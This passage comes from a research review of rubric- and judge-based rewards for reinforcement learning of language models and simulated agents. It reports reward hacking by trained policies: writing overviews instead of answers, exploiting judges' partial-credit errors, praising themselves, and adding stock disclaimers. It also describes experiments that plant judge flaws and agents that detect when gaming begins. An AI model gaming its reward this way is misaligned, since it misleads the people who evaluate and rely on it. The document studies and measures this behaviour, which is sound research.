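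Checklists beat the better reward model by less than a point on InFoBench, which, like the training checklists, breaks instructions into separate requirements. The Skywork reward model did better on the two tests of general conversation. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Checklists look better for instructions with many specific demands, but a good reward model may still be the better choice for ordinary chat.

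How the researchers wrote the checklists also mattered. When a model extracted the items from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 69.5% on the strict IFEval check, below its starting point. The successful version first showed answers of varying quality to the model and asked it to list the ways they could fail. For a base model without instruction training, training with these checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7%, but imitating example conversations raised it to 55.8%.

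Viswanathan and colleagues also saw signs of gaming in early experiments, where some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, they added to every checklist a maximum-weight item that required a direct response without off-topic material.

### Accurate judges and useful rewards

The Skywork reward model picked the preferred answer more often than the checklists did on RewardBench, which tests judges on fixed answers. On the difficult chat questions, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklists 80.7%. Yet the policy trained with the checklists did better than the one trained with Skywork on all three instruction-following benchmarks.

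Two later papers report the same mismatch. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) found that a rubric-based judge with higher preference accuracy didn't necessarily train a better policy. Training the rubric writer to predict preferences also made its rubrics less faithful.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. The researchers trained policies on Gunjal and colleagues' science prompts, changing only the training judge. With a compact judge built on Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's average rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, higher than the score of a policy trained with a larger judge that generates its verdicts as text. GPT-4o did the final grading instead of the training judge, although both used the same kind of rubric.

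Larger versions of the compact judge tended to score most of the policy's answers near the top of the scale. Nearly equal scores provide little training signal for GRPO, even when the high scores are accurate.

### A small gain under a second judge

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of how a gain can shrink. They took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions with expert-written criteria, and held back 81 of them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judging cost about $12.

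On the 81 prompts, the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Average length fell by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so the higher score didn't come from padding.

Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the reward and these scores. The researchers also used the same 81 prompts to select the best of ten saved versions of the policy. This selection raises the score even if training did nothing, because chance variation makes some versions score higher than others. It could account for about 0.02 of the 0.039 gain, given the spread of scores in this run and assuming that the chance errors in the versions' scores are independent.

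When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from both models, the selected policy scored 0.023 higher than the starting model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Chance differences between the new and old answers may explain part of the drop. On IFEval, eight of nine instruction types held steady or improved, but the overall change wasn't significant either. It is therefore unclear whether the policy improved by any measure other than its training judge. The run also didn't include a rival reward for comparison.

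### Research plans compared by experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked people to judge the results. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric of ten criteria for a good plan to reach each goal. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 6,872 machine learning goals. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans during training, using the rubric and a reference solution. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

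Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. The penalty also makes the human comparison more informative, because the trained policy couldn't win just by writing much longer plans.

Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts assessing each goal. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of their assessments. When all three agreed, they preferred its plan 31 times and the other plan twice. The policy's average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

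| Question put to the experts | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The last row shows a fault that the training judge did not detect. The judge scored the plans as more efficient as training went on, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored them as less efficient, and the experts agreed with Claude. Claude is a stronger model that had helped select the training goals and criteria but supplied none of the reward. After about step 120, the training judge's overall score also kept rising while Claude's no longer rose with it, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A rise in rubric score can conceal larger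 losses than this, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes its title from that problem.

The experts compared the trained policy only with its starting model, so their verdict supports the training method as a whole. The closest thing to a comparison with another reward is a set of smaller runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy, which Claude graded. The starting model met 12.0% of the criteria. Training raised this to 20.9% with the general guidelines alone, 19.8% with the goal-specific criteria alone and 29.7% with both. Claude also used both to grade, so the evaluation most closely matched the training of the policy that was trained on both.

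In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks with known answers, so a judge could not have inflated the gains. But the paper's abstract compares the trained model only with its starting model, not with one trained on other rewards.

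*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a blinded comparison between two trained systems that write research reports. Three evaluators rated each of 30 pairs. The new system won 12, tied 10 and lost 8. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large among the 20 decided pairs would occur about half the time. Thirty pairs are too few to detect a modest difference.

### Adding a rubric to a reward with known answers

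The best-controlled result from late 2026 is on a narrower task, rewriting questions as search queries. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. A fixed search system then fetched passages, and a script checked whether they contained the known answer.

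Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the question's meaning, keeping names and other key details, being specific, and being well formed. They tested the policies on 9,000 questions.

| Reward | Answer in the top three passages | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
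| 1 if the search finds the answer, otherwise 0 | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| A few levels of search success | 68.5% | 17.5% |
| Finely graded search success | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Finely graded search success plus the rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

The last column gives the share of prompts on which eight queries from the untrained model received different rewards, which GRPO needs to learn. Finer grading of search success raised this share from 6.5% to 41.4%, but the trained policy still did no better than using the original question unchanged. The rubric raised the share only slightly further, yet the policy trained with it found the answer for up to 185 more questions. The rubric's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from its criteria for a good query, and less from having more distinct scores.

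Three weights for the rubric produced results within 0.4 points of one another, so the gain doesn't depend on a particular weight. Two language models that weren't used in training and weren't given the rubric also rated the final answers. Their average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In this experiment, the search part of the reward and the main test both used known answers, although Bansal and colleagues present the method as one that doesn't need them. The rubric therefore worked alongside a reward that already penalised queries that failed to find the answer. Such a penalty is usually unavailable when training a policy to write letters to patients.

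## Training runs checked by a second measure of quality

Two studies from 2026 applied a second measure of quality to policies throughout training to see when the training reward stopped tracking it. One used ordinary judges and looked for flaws in them that the policies exploited. The other planted a known flaw in a judge and observed the policy learning to exploit it.

### Four runs and three reference judges

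Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, published the first study in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from the public collection RubricHub and had been written by language models. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same.

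The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. The researchers therefore call GPT-4o-mini the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones.

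The two training judges are closer together when measured against human labels. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. The weak judge's macro F1 against these labels was 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, and the strong judge's was 0.80 in both. The three reference judges scored between 0.79 and 0.81. They matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did, so they aren't necessarily right when they disagree with it. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which may differ from those of a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge.

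### New credit that the reference judges reject

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had each policy answer the same 300 test prompts. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met and had marked it as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

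Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria of equal weight. If all three reference judges reject one of them and two of the three reject another, the rate is 25%, because only the unanimous rejection counts.

Under the weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These larger policies earned higher scores from the reference judges, but their share of wrong new credit grew just as fast.

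The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds because they don't count a criterion that only one or two of the three reference judges reject. The rates are lower bounds only if all three judges are rarely wrong about the same criterion. The judges' unanimous rejections matched the experts' labels about as well as a single reference judge's verdicts did, with a macro F1 of about 0.80.

The rate can also rise because genuine gains become rarer. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, a larger share of its new credit will come from chance differences between answers. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the researchers report that the number of wrongly credited criteria also rose during training.

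A rate of 65% means that 65% of the latest gains were false, not 65% of the policy's whole score. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. Its score from the reference judges, which had to agree unanimously, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks the same kind of divergence, points out that a judge with a constant bias can't cause it, because the bias would shift the whole curve equally.

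HealthBench scores showed the same rise and decline. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its prompts.

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 but still finished well above its starting point. (The paper reports a loss of a quarter, but its scores give 19%.) Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference between the curves.

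### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge gave new credit and all three reference judges rejected it. They sorted the cases into three types. The examples here come from the letter about the lung scan:

- **Partial credit (36.0%):** The criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them. If the criterion is "asks the patient to have a second scan and explains why", the judge credits "please have another scan in six months", which gives no reason.
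- **Implied content (34.6%):** The judge fills in something that the answer doesn't state. If the criterion is "states that this scan can't rule out cancer", the judge credits "we would like to scan you again to be sure".
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one. If the criterion is "explains that such spots are usually harmless", the judge credits "small spots on the lung are common".

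The grading prompt told the judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, except for lists of examples introduced by phrases such as "for example". Judges that gave credit when an answer met only some of the required parts were therefore failing to follow a direct instruction. Peng and colleagues found the same fault in leading judges tested on fixed answers.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and in both subjects, and it barely changed during training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. GPT-5.4, one of the reference judges, described each failure, and a smaller version of it sorted the descriptions. GPT-5.4 was instructed to begin every description with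 "The verifier failed because it", so it could not answer that the training judge had been right.

### A signal for when to stop

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also developed a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. They give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers when it sees only the question:

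gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.2 means that each token is, on geometric average, about 82% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap closer to zero means that the policy, given only the question, writes more like it does when it can also read the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score (correlations 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Under the weak judge, the gap and the reference score both peaked around the middle of training, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end and so gave no indication of when to stop. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because answers grew most under the weak judge, by a factor of 4.1 in medicine, yet the gap stopped closing in those runs.

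The method works because answers written with the rubric are a good target. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical rubrics, the reference judges scored its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 when it answered without the rubrics. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. Much of the rubric score therefore depends on having the rubric's list of points, which a policy can only try to predict from the question.

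Stopping at the right step made only a small difference. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the step with the highest training reward reduced the reference score by 0.45% to 1.81%, while choosing by the gap reduced it by at most 0.13%.

The gap also can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training. By then, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

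### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested that policy on 500 medical prompts by having the three reference judges compare its answers with those of the base model it started from. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. A weak judge misapplying the rubric therefore can't explain the difference.

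The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on several qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts, base model | Medical prompts, trained model | HealthBench, base model | HealthBench, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
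| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The loss was much smaller on HealthBench, where the judges without the rubric preferred the base model 57% of the time when both groups of judges picked a winner. The loss also depended on the training judge and the subject. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points under the strong judge and 1.65 under the weak judge. The policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

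The judges without a rubric still had a written standard. Their prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. This favours short answers, since an answer three times as long would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. The standard may still be sensible for medical advice, because a patient can act on any false claim.

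The wording of such a prompt can reverse a result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared several trained policies with their base model. GPT-5.4 preferred one of these policies, trained with a modified reward, on 14.3% of medical prompts when given Mahmoud and colleagues' judging prompt and on 65.2% when given another team's. The size of the preference for the base model, and perhaps its direction, may therefore depend on the judging prompt, though Ryu and colleagues didn't try the second one on a policy trained with the ordinary rubric reward.

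The finding held up when Ryu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompt. They used the same base model and rubric collection but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With an ordinary rubric reward, the trained model won 3.1% of comparisons on medical prompts, and its answers became nearly four times as long. On science prompts it won 38.6%, close to Mahmoud and colleagues' figure.

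*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the effect depends on the task. In clinical consultation, training raised a policy's coverage of the expected content by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. A judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a smaller loss, so a developer who checks a policy with a closely related judge may underestimate the damage. Both of the study's judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed in science.

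Some of the successful runs in the previous section also included a length limit or a penalty for failure. For example, Goel and colleagues set a word limit, and Bansal and colleagues combined their rubric with a search test.

### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the medical answers got worse because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which require an answer to include something, and absence-based ones, which require it to avoid a fault. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based ones carried 8.6%, and the remaining criteria fitted neither group. About half of the weight was for specific statements, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy.

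Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might mislead or go off topic. HealthBench is better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones, and quality fell less there.

Training changed how often answers met each type of criterion:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
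|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence-based criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other faults to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence-based criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores for safety disclaimers had one of the largest gains. A policy can meet many of these criteria by adding a stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor. However, judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe.

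The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. To see whether these changes were related, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt across training. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading because hard questions tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

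These are correlations, and the researchers say they don't establish the cause. One way to test the explanation is to give absence-based criteria more weight, which Ryu and colleagues had a language model do before training. The trained model's win rate against the base model rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical prompts but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Its answers stayed almost as long.

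This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the rubrics already contain the right absence-based criteria but give them too little weight. The rubrics may lack the necessary criteria, or the judge may be poor at applying them, just as Gemini 3 Flash was poor at recognising overlong answers. A larger increase in weight might also have helped more.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

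In the Scale AI runs, several flaws could affect the reward at once, and the correct score was uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding a flaw of their own. They call their system CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Its training reward has two parts:

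training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

One judge uses the rubric to give each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for one feature unrelated to the rubric and sets the bonus to 1 if the answer contains it and 0 otherwise. The feature is either a particular kind of wording, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. Adding the feature can therefore give an answer with a clean score of 0.5 as much reward as a perfect answer without it.

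The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tried each of the four features on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health), for eight settings in total.

The "clean" score excludes the bonus, but the judge that assigns the score may still have flaws. When two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 points in training, their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

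### When gaming begins

CHERRL defines onset, the step at which gaming begins, using two measures. The first is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is always worth 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means 20% of the answers received the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature according to fixed text-matching rules. Onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, have reached their thresholds.

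Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers combined three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common result of the twelve combinations as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range. Neither measure depends on whether the clean score has stopped rising, so the onset marks when a habit becomes common, which may be before it does any harm.

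Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings, where the training reward kept climbing after gaming began while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never adopted the warm closing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features are too rare in such answers for the policy to discover them in the time available.

Gaming the reward also lowered the policies' scores on separate tests. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bonus. A bonus for particular wording reduced the trained score to 44.4%, and one for warm closing phrases reduced it to 43.2%, both still slightly above the starting score. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1%. All three policies that gamed the reward on VerInstruct ended below their starting score on a test of following precise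 instructions.

Self-praise also appears without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* reports that the judge in an ordinary rubric-trained run could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

### Why policies find some flaws sooner

The onset came as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues explain this by how often the feature appears in good answers early in training. They measure it with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

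odds ratio = odds that a good answer contains the feature / odds that any other answer contains it.

If 20 out of 100 good answers contain the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 out of 100 other answers contain it, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is about 0.38, so the feature is more typical of poor answers.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
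| VerInstruct | Particular wording | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Particular wording | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |

When GRPO reinforces a good answer, it also reinforces the answer's incidental features. A phrase that often appears in good answers therefore becomes more common both because of the bonus and because the rest of the answer scores well. A phrase found mainly in poor answers spreads more slowly, because the answer receives the bonus but scores badly otherwise.

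The evidence for this explanation is limited. Within each set of prompts, runs with lower odds ratios have a later onset, but this pattern does not hold when the two sets are combined. With only three runs per set, both sets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 36.

The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held. But they tested only one feature on each set of prompts, so they couldn't check the relationship within a set. At both bonus sizes, the feature with the higher odds ratio had the later onset. Larger bonuses did lead to earlier gaming. For particular wording on HealthBench, the onset moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

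How fast a feature spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. In every run except the one with the fixed layout, five of the six, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to use each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size.

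### Finding the onset in a training log

Researchers can use CHERRL to test methods for detecting gaming because they know when the gaming starts. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can call tools, to search the training records. It reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from any step, runs its own calculations, and keeps track of its hypotheses. It can't see the clean score, the bonus or the text-matching rules. It typically compares answers from early and late in training, picks out a suspicious habit, and then searches for the steps at which the habit began to spread.

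The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general programming agent, running on the same language model (Qwen3.5-plus). They also tried a simpler monitor that used this model to inspect three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without tools or memory of earlier steps.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
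| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| HealthBench, warm closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| HealthBench, particular wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |

The detection agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that the agent's estimate was still within the range. No estimate was more than six steps outside its range. Claude Code was off by 33 steps on average with the same model, and by 45 to 70 with various Claude models. Each run of the detection agent cost about five cents.

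The agent was less reliable at identifying what the policy had learned. On HealthBench, it labelled the particular wording as padding, although its evidence included the right phrase. A developer who relied only on the label might add a length penalty, which would not fix the flaw.

All six runs contained gaming, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming. The agent also worked from complete records after training had finished. It could compare an early answer with one from hundreds of steps later, which a developer watching for the first signs of gaming can't do.

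### Natural flaws and planted flaws

CHERRL can measure the effect of a flaw because the bonus is known, but the planted flaw is much simpler than most natural ones. The bonus is equally large on every prompt, whatever the rubric. A real judge that accepts "we will keep an eye on this" as a request for a second scan gives undeserved credit only when the rubric contains such a criterion, and only up to the points that criterion carries. CHERRL's onset steps therefore don't predict how soon an ordinary run will go wrong. Adding a bonus also can't show what happens when a rubric leaves something out.

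The Scale AI runs include both natural judge errors and natural omissions, but their causes are harder to separate. They also show no sudden onset. With the weak judge, 39% of the new medical credit was already wrong at the first measurement, and the share then grew gradually. A method that detects when a new habit appears may not work as well on errors present from the start.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined parts of both designs. They left the judges' natural flaws in place and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. For 14 types of empty or deceptive answer, they measured how often the policy wrote that type before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get each type's exposure. If 4% of the policy's answers are of one type and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 answers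 will reward that type about six times.

The 36 main runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics questions, using seven judges. In 12 runs the policy began exploiting the judge, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only six of those runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in two. An error that looks serious in a test on fixed answers can therefore be harmless in training.

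Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. When few answers in a group are correct, a wrongly accepted one scores further above the group average, and GRPO reinforced it about 2.6 times as much as on easy questions. Exposure doesn't predict what happens later, though. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

Lyu and colleagues had to make the policy's bad habits more common to get these results. Before this change, only 19 of 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, and policies that hadn't been given the habits didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The judges also compared each answer with a known solution and accepted or rejected it as a whole. Under a rubric, the comparable habits would be much less unusual. One example is giving a recommendation without its reason, which an untrained policy probably does often.

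## Simulated worlds and generated images, where success can be checked

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can often check whether an agent did what the instruction asked. Researchers can then train the agent on a judge's scores and use the program to count how many of those scores were wrong. Such a program may not exist for a robot's pose or a generated picture, but a person can usually tell at a glance whether the result matches the instruction.

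### A reward model trained on finished examples

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained an agent to rearrange coloured blocks on a small grid. A typical instruction meant "put a red circle above a blue square". Programs that check such instructions become hard to write as the world and the language grow, so their system, AGILE, learned the reward from examples.

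AGILE trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. The policy takes an instruction and moves the blocks. The reward model is a discriminator, a network trained to tell two kinds of example apart. Given an instruction c and a grid state s, it estimates the probability D(c, s) that the state fulfils the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 when D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

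The discriminator's positive examples come from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with states that fulfil them. Its negative examples are states that the policy recently reached, paired with the instruction it was given. This works at first because an untrained policy almost never succeeds. As the policy improves, more of these negative examples are real successes, and the discriminator learns to reject them. This makes the discriminator less accurate, which in turn makes the policy worse.

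To fix this, the researchers ranked the policy's states by D and discarded the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Discarding the top 75% worked best. When they discarded fewer, the policy learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Because the filter relies on the discriminator's own scores, it also removes failed states that the discriminator wrongly scores highly, which are the examples that would correct the mistake.

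That did little harm in this simple world. The researchers also wrote a program to check success, which they didn't use to train AGILE. By this check, the AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on the program's rewards, and also trained to predict them, reached 99.9%. AGILE did equally well on instructions held out from training. But it needed many examples: it succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000, and the best results took more than 100,000.

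The discriminator also remained useful after the world changed. When the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the discriminator frozen raised success to 69.3%.

### Settling the meaning of "above"

The instruction "put a red circle above a blue square" is ambiguous. A circle in the top right corner of the grid is higher than a square in the bottom left, but not everyone would call it "above". Bahdanau and colleagues took the word to mean the position directly above, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The instruction didn't state this rule, but every positive example followed it, and a circle two rows up could appear only among the policy's failures, so the discriminator learned the strict reading. If the positive examples had followed the looser reading, the same instruction would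 have produced a different reward.

A discriminator can also learn an unintended rule from its examples. If the blue square had always been in the left half of the grid, it might have learned to require that too. AGILE's examples avoid this problem by varying everything that doesn't matter, which is easy when a program generates them.

A harder task had 36 instructions for arranging blocks into shapes, such as an L in any position or orientation. The researchers trained the discriminator on 100,000 of the about 390 million correct states. They wrote no checking program for this task, but judged 200 final states by eye and found the right shape in 58%. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where four blocks of another colour got in the way. It tended towards the right shape even when it failed, so its main difficulty was probably moving around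 the obstacles rather than understanding the instruction.

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

AGILE learned the meaning of its instructions from scratch. Later systems got that meaning from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pictures and captions apart.

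Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity of the two vectors as the reward for a simulated humanoid robot:

R(s) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|).

Here t is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and v is the vector for an image of the robot in state s. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. CLIP needs no examples of the task.

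An image vector also encodes things unrelated to the goal. To reduce their influence, the researchers added a baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", which describes the scene without the goal. With t and v scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)v − t|²,

where p is the point closest to v on the line through the baseline's vector and the goal's vector. The setting α runs from 0, which gives the plain cosine, to 1, which ignores every difference between images except movement along that line.

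In an invented example with three-number vectors, the baseline is (1, 0, 0) and the goal is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The last number represents something irrelevant, such as a shadow. A kneeling robot with a long shadow has the vector (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), and a robot that only crouches and has no shadow has (0.96, 0.28, 0). The plain cosine gives the kneeling robot 0.80 and the crouching one 0.94, so the wrong pose scores higher. With α = 1, the kneeling robot scores almost 1.00 and the crouching one stays at 0.94.

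The researchers tried eight poses, using the plain cosine. A single rater, one of the researchers, watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, while "standing on one leg" and "arms crossed" both scored 0%. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, which has round feet. "Hands on hips" and "arms crossed" look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP can't detect such small differences.

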